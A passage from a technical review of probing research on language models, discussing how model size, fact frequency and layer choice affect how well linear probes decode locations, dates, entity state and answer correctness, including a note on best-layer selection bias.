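The sudden jump in their experiment depends on every biography being equally common. Real places vary in how often they appear, from London to villages mentioned in a handful of documents, so the jump would come at a different model size for each. Many small jumps over a wide range of sizes would add up to a smooth curve, like the one Godey and colleagues found for places in Pythia.

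How often a fact appears in the training text also affects whether a linear method can decode it. In some language models, a single linear map can take the hidden state for a country to its capital, such as from France to Paris. Such a map tends to work only if the two names in each pair appear together often enough. To work reliably, it needs an average of about 4,400 joint appearances per pair in OLMo-1B but only 2,000 in OLMo-7B. GPT-J, with 6B parameters, needs about 1,100, so size isn't the only influence. These thresholds are for relations between names, and the equivalent for coordinates is unknown.

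### How recall changes with size and frequency

Tests of recall give broader evidence than these thresholds, although they measure models' answers rather than their hidden states. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, including the founding years of little-known institutions and the specialities of computer scientists. Across 93 open models from 135M to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of size, with an R² of 0.910.

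Newer models of a given size did no better than older ones. After accounting for size, accuracy changed by 0.0013 per month, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Li argues that better training methods can compress skills such as reasoning but not an arbitrary founding year. Training text may still matter at a given size, as the gap between Llama-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B suggests.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effects of size and frequency together. They asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For the 16 ordinary transformers among them, from 1B to 405B parameters, they fitted

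quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variance. Its coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in model size makes up for a more than thousandfold drop in the number of works on a topic. That ratio is a poor guide to individual facts, because extra papers on a topic mostly add new facts instead of repeating old ones.

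The references that models got right became more obscure as models grew. The median correct reference from Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B base model. Even the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works.

Smith and colleagues explain these results by interference, arguing that frequent facts have a stronger signal and larger models have less noise. They can't distinguish this from Gu and colleagues' explanation with their data, because both explanations predict that larger models recall rarer facts. They also couldn't vary frequency and size independently, and the larger models may have had better training data.

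Something similar could be happening with maps. The gains on New York City are weak evidence for this, because the probes there were barely more accurate than predictions from spelling alone. Wu and colleagues' test on famous cities fits the idea better, because probe accuracy did not visibly rise with model size, but the test was small.

### Different predictions

If larger models keep finer waves, the positions of both famous and obscure places should become more precise. The order of towns within a country should improve even after a researcher removes the country information, and unexplained variance should fall faster for dates than for maps as models keep more components. In Llama-2, however, unexplained variance fell by 23% for historical figures from 7B to 70B, compared with 32% for American places. The proximity error on world places also stayed flat, which is hard to reconcile with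 a general gain in precision.

If interference is the explanation, width should matter even when the number of parameters stays the same. The gains should also extend well beyond stored facts, because a noisy hidden state would blur grammar and the contents of a box as much as the location of a town. Li and Kim found an improvement on grammar, which fits this prediction. But models of equal width should also score similarly unless they differ in some other important way, and binding probes gave very different scores at the same width.

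If the improvement comes from capacity, it should depend more on the total number of parameters than on width, and it should vary with how often a name appears in the training text. Entity state should benefit much less because the model reads those facts in the prompt. Mixture-of-experts models can be used to test this. In Li's data, their factual accuracy was predicted better by total parameters (R² = 0.67) than by the number active for each token (R² = 0.41). But on the binding task, OLMoE-1B-7B did no better than Pythia-1B despite its extra parameters.

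Both results fit the capacity explanation, although the models in Li's comparison also differ in width. The fall in large errors between Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B fits it too, since a model that has never stored a town's location may put it in the wrong country. A more direct test would be to group places by how often their names appear in the Pile and plot probe error against Pythia size for each group. If capacity is the main limit, error should stop falling at a smaller model size for common places than for rare ones. The curves should have similar shapes if the main limit is interference or missing waves.

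## Which layers carry the information in small and large models

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and Llama-2-70B has 80, so comparing their probe scores at the same layer number would be unfair to the larger model. Layer 19 is past the middle of the 7B model but less than a quarter of the way through the 70B model. Matching by relative depth pairs layer 19 of the 7B model with layer 48 of the 70B model, both about 60% of the way through. Gurnee and Tegmark compared their three Llama-2 models at this depth.

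Comparing layers by relative depth assumes that a larger model spreads the same work over more layers. A larger model could instead finish that work in the same number of layers and use the rest for something else, and then it would be better to compare layers by number. Depth also doesn't always increase with size. Pythia-1B, for example, has fewer layers than Pythia-410M.

### Places and dates

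In Gurnee and Tegmark's results, probe accuracy follows much the same curve across layers for all six datasets. It rises smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levels off, so the plateau starts around layer 16 in Llama-2-7B and around layer 40 in Llama-2-70B. The larger model seems to build up the information over more layers, which supports comparing layers by relative depth. But the halfway point is only approximate, so the relative depth where the plateau starts could still shift modestly with model size.

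Two other studies seem to disagree about where accuracy peaks. Godey and colleagues found that the last layer was generally the best. Barenholtz tested ten of the 32 layers in each of two models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B, and chose the best using a fifth of the training names, which were held out for validation. Layer 24 was best for places in both models, while the best layer for historical figures was 28 in Pythia and 24 in Llama.

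Barenholtz's scores suggest that these choices matter little. In the table, layer 0 is the token's embedding before any processing. The layer 19 scores come from random splits of nearly the same items, so small differences between the last two columns may be due to the items rather than the layers.

| Model | Target | R², layer 0 | R², layer 19 | R², chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Latitude / longitude | 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.79 (layer 24) |
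| Pythia-2.8B | Year of death | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.70 (layer 28) |
| Llama-2-7B | Latitude / longitude | 0.49 / 0.56 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.88 (layer 24) |
| Llama-2-7B | Year of death | 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.78 (layer 24) |

Moving from layer 19 to the chosen layer changes R² by at most 0.02. The curve is so flat that a slightly different set of test names could move the peak by several layers. Barenholtz also skipped most layers, so the true peak for places could be anywhere between layers 20 and 28. This uncertainty is unlikely to affect the Llama-2 size comparison, because the gains from 7B to 70B (0.030 on places and 0.050 on historical figures) are larger than the changes from moving the probe within the 7B model's plateau.

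Godey and colleagues kept finding the peak at the last layer, so accuracy must have kept rising slightly to the end in most of their models. If the 17 layers from 16 to 32 were equally good and differed only by noise, the last would come out best in only about one model in 17.

The different prompts are an unlikely cause, because only the first two words of Godey and colleagues' question, "Where is X in the world?", can affect the hidden state at the name. Model size is a more likely cause. Their smallest Pythia models have only six layers, and a model that needs all six to work out what a name refers to would have no plateau. But Gurnee and Tegmark saw a plateau in Pythia models that overlap in size with these. Godey and colleagues also don't list the best layer for each model, so it is unclear whether the peak moves earlier as models grow.

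### From the pieces of a name to the next word

A model first has to combine the tokens that make up a name. Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the place and person names into more than one token, with a median of three. At layer 0, the hidden state at the end of "Caspian Sea" contains only the embedding of the last token. That can still indicate a rough location, because many name endings are typical of one region. In later layers, attention brings in information from the earlier tokens. Gurnee and Tegmark found that writing names entirely in capitals made the probes less accurate, probably because this splits the names into unfamiliar tokens that are harder to combine.

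To test how much of the rise in accuracy comes from combining the tokens in each name, Barenholtz averaged their input embeddings. This raised R² for year of death from 0.34 to 0.52 in Pythia-2.8B and from 0.31 to 0.52 in Llama-2-7B, about half of the rise between layer 0 and the chosen layer. For latitude, averaging accounted for only about a tenth of the rise. But an average ignores the order of the tokens and can't identify which entity they refer to, so the test may understate how much the model gains by assembling the name properly.

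Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier research that traced factual recall to the early and middle layers. In those layers, the MLP, which processes each token separately, adds facts about the subject to the hidden state, usually at the subject's last token. If the model recalls a town's location in the same way, probe accuracy should stop rising around the middle of the model, as it does in Gurnee and Tegmark's results. The four space and time neurons that they switched off in Llama-2-7B are in layers 18 to 20, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. They searched for neurons whose weights match a probe's direction, and a probe trained on a middle layer would tend to match neurons near that layer.

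The remaining layers have to predict the next token. After "Lille", that might be a comma or the word "is", and neither requires an exact latitude. But each layer adds its result to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the location can stay there unless later layers cancel it or obscure it with other information. Probe accuracy would then level off instead of declining.

The model can also move information to a later token. For news headlines, Gurnee and Tegmark got noticeably better results when they added a full stop and probed the hidden state at that token. They suggest that models store a summary of the sentence at the full stop. Even at the best layer, a probe on the wrong token can therefore miss much of the information the model has computed.

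### Entity state and the last layer

The last layer can be a very poor choice for probing binding. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared their binding probe's accuracy on the best and last layers of Pythia-1.4B at seven training checkpoints. The gap grew from each checkpoint to the next and reached 0.317 at the end of training. At that point, the probe on the last layer scored 2.3 times the baseline of 0.167, or about 0.38, so the best layer must have scored about 0.70. Picking the best of many noisy scores could explain some of the gap, but 0.317 is far too large for that to be the main cause.

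The probe reads the hidden state at the token just before the model's answer, and by the last layer that state has to produce the answer, right or wrong. In a steering experiment on the same task, the fully trained model answered 32% of trials correctly, close to the last-layer probe's 38%. A likely explanation is that the late layers strengthen the answer the model is going to give, making the correct one harder for a linear probe to find when the two differ. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that the gap doesn't show that the last layer has lost the information.

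The boxes task fits this explanation. Tang and colleagues got their highest probe accuracy in CodeLlama-13B around the last layers, and that model usually does better on its first word. When a puzzle had one added object, the model's first word was a correct object 91% of the time. If the model is about to name an object that is in the box, the late layers and the probe favour the same objects.

Tang and colleagues also asked whether models work through the changes to a box one layer at a time. In the example puzzle, a model's early layers could start with the peach in Box 1, its middle layers could add the watch, and its late layers could add the apple. Deeper models would then have a clear advantage, because they could apply more changes.

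Tang and colleagues tested whether models update the state of the box layer by layer. They trained separate probes for each earlier state, all at the last token of the question. If the updates happened layer by layer, the probes for earlier states should peak in earlier layers than the probes for the final state. Instead, all the states became decodable around the same layers, whatever the number of changes, in both CodeLlama-13B, which has 40 layers, and Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80. So the larger model doesn't seem to use its extra 40 layers to update the box in more steps.

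Other researchers have found layer-by-layer updating in small models trained specifically to combine a series of rearrangements. Tang and colleagues suspect that the models in their study don't need it, because the text names every object that moves. Their result may therefore not apply to puzzles whose answer never appears in the text.

The choice of layer also weakens one of their other results. When they looked for a running record of each box's contents earlier in the text, they probed only the last layer, because accuracy at the end of the question had been highest there. But partway through the text, the last layer has to predict the next word of an instruction, which doesn't require listing a box's contents. They could have missed a record in the middle layers, especially given how much binding accuracy dropped at the last layer of Pythia-1.4B.

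No published comparison shows how the best layer for entity state changes with model size. Ravulapalli and Chadha probed the middle layer at all five Pythia sizes. If the best layer is near the middle at some sizes and later at others, part of the difference they found between sizes comes from the choice of layer. That choice probably doesn't explain why probes on the 410M model stayed near the baseline, because the model's own answers were also no better than guessing.

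### Whether an answer is correct

The widest recent comparison of layers across model sizes is about a different property, whether an answer is correct. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They gave each of 11 models a question followed by a right or a wrong answer, and probed the last token at every layer. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

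| Model | Parameters | Layers | Relative depth of best layer | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124M | 12 | 100% | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355M | 24 | 100% | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large | 774M | 36 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1B | 16 | 56% | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3B | 28 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 32 | 53% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.5B | 28 | 61% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 7B | 28 | 75% | 0.94 |
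| Qwen2.5-14B | 14B | 48 | 69% | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2B | 26 | 62% | 0.93 |
| Mistral-7B | 7B | 32 | 75% | 0.92 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the best layer moves earlier as models grow, but this trend does not appear within any one model family. The table seems to support it only when the families are combined, because the three smallest models, all GPT-2, peak at the last layer and the rest peak between 46% and 75% of depth. In Llama 3, the best layer goes from 56% to 46% and back to 53% as size increases. In Qwen, it is later in the two larger models than in the smallest.

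The contrast is therefore between GPT-2 and the other models, which differ in more than size. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and had much less training text. Cho and colleagues also point out that all their models below 1B parameters are base models and all those from 1B upwards are instruction-tuned, so they can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of size. A shortage of layers can't explain the contrast, since GPT-2 Large has 36, more than Llama-3.1-8B. Running the same test on the Pythia family would help isolate the effect of size, because those models are all base models trained on nearly the same text.

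The exact depths are also uncertain, because scores vary by about 0.01 to 0.04 between subsets of the data. If nearby layers score almost the same, as they do for places, a difference in depth of ten percentage points between two Llama models may only reflect this variation.

Cho and colleagues describe a sequence of stages similar to the one for names. Early layers extract features of individual tokens, middle layers combine them into meaning, and later layers make correctness available to a linear probe. They found that probe weights from nearby layers had an average similarity of 0.81 within each stage but changed between stages. By one estimate, the hidden states varied along 20 to 55 dimensions in early layers and only 8 to 12 at the best layer.

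### What the model's own output favours at each layer

An older study, *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?*, tested three sizes of Llama-2 without training probes. For each layer, it recorded which of several possible answers got the highest probability, presumably by applying the model's final matrix to the hidden state at that layer. Accuracy on factual questions was very low in the lower layers, rose sharply later and was highest at the last layer in all three sizes.

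This is consistent with the plateau that starts halfway through the same models. A trained probe can learn whatever direction a layer uses for latitude, while the final matrix can decode only what is already in the form of an output. A fact could therefore be in the hidden state by layer 16 but not take that form until layer 30. Together, the results suggest that the models retrieve facts in the first half of their layers and turn them into words in the second.

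Accuracy on arithmetic sometimes peaked in slightly earlier layers. In the 7B model, layers 28 and 29 did better than layer 32 on calculations with long numbers. When the correct answers to mathematics problems were translated into other languages and the wrong answers were left in English, accuracy fell in the later layers, which is expected if those layers prepare English output. The fall was much smaller in the upper layers of the 70B model, one of the few signs in this study that a larger model uses its late layers differently.

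The study also found that the first 15 layers performed almost identically at all three sizes, even though layer 15 is almost halfway through the 7B model and less than a fifth of the way through the 70B model. On facts and arithmetic, however, all three models were close to guessing in those layers, so for those tasks the similarity is only weak evidence that layer number matters more than relative depth.

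Factual accuracy rose only from 57.9% at 7B to 58.7% at 70B, which is hard to reconcile with the gains on places and dates. The questions may partly explain this. In one, the model has to complete "Bordeaux and ___ are twin cities", and in another it has to name something the G20 consists of. Llama-2-70B could contain much more factual information than the 7B model and still not choose the expected answer to questions like these.

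### Features across the Pythia models

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) studied all ten Pythia models in *The Birth of Knowledge*. They ran about 26,000 exam questions through Pythia-12B and trained a sparse autoencoder on its hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes each hidden state using a few features from a learned list. Theirs had 512 features, and each question could activate only one. A language model wrote a label for each feature, such as "Newton's Laws Applications" or "Warranty Types in Law", and they kept the labels that reliably predicted when the feature would activate.

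They then rotated the hidden states of each smaller model to match those of the 12B model as closely as possible, and counted how many of the features ever became active. Fewer than 5% of the features became active in models below 200M parameters. The share was about 95% at 410M and stayed high in all the larger models.

The jump is much sharper than anything in the place data and may partly result from the method. Each question activates only the strongest feature, so a small model whose rotated states are slightly off target could activate the same few features every time, even if it distinguishes physics from law well. Using a new autoencoder for each model would avoid this. If the jump is real, one possible cause is depth, since Pythia-160M has 12 layers and Pythia-410M has 24.

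Sawmya and colleagues compared layers only in Pythia-12B, which has 36. The hidden states formed three blocks by similarity: layers 1 to 3, which stay close to the token embeddings, layers 4 to 35, and layer 36 alone. Features from the earliest layers faded in the middle of the model and partly returned at the end. Features from layers 10 and 15 were active mainly near those layers. The last layer of a large model is an unusual place to probe because it differs sharply even from the layer before it. It is unknown whether the last layer of a six-layer model differs in the same way.

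### Choosing the best of many layers

A deeper model can also get a higher score just because it has more layers to choose from. Suppose all L layers of a model are equally good, with a true accuracy of μ, and each measured accuracy differs from μ by random noise with standard deviation s. If the researcher reports the best layer, the expected score is

expected best = μ + s × √(1 − ρ) × m(L)

Here m(L) is the average value of the largest of L random draws from a standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the noise at any two layers. Noise is usually correlated across layers because researchers test every layer on the same items and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states.

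With 400 test trials and a true accuracy of 0.5, s is 0.025. The table shows how far the best layer's score would exceed the true accuracy.

| Layers | Example | m(L) | Excess, independent noise | Excess, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Pythia-70M | 1.27 | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| 12 | Pythia-160M | 1.63 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| 32 | Llama-2-7B | 2.07 | 0.052 | 0.016 |
| 80 | Llama-2-70B | 2.43 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

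An 80-layer model would thus score 0.01 to 0.03 higher than a six-layer model of the same quality. This is small next to most differences between model sizes, but it always favours the deeper model, so repeating the experiment on more models wouldn't average it out. It matters most for binding probes, which use a few hundred trials. The place data has almost 8,000 test names, so the noise is much smaller. Godey and colleagues don't describe a separate set of names for choosing the layer, but any inflation in their scores should be tiny compared with the rise of 0.41 from Pythia-14M to Pythia-2.8B.

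Researchers can avoid the bias by choosing the layer on one set of items and measuring accuracy on another, as Barenholtz did. Cho and colleagues checked their own scores by choosing the layer again using only the data in each training set. The scores changed by 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and by 0.026 in the opposite direction for GPT-2 Large, so the original scores were not consistently inflated.

Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded an older set of Pythia results in which the layer had been chosen for its test accuracy, and relied on a fixed middle layer instead. A fixed layer removes the selection bias, but it can favour some models over others. If Cho and colleagues had probed every model at 60% depth, they would have stopped well short of GPT-2's best layer but close to the best layer of most newer models, so the gap between GPT-2 and the newer models would probably have looked larger. Choosing the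 layer separately for each model, on items kept out of the final test, avoids both problems.
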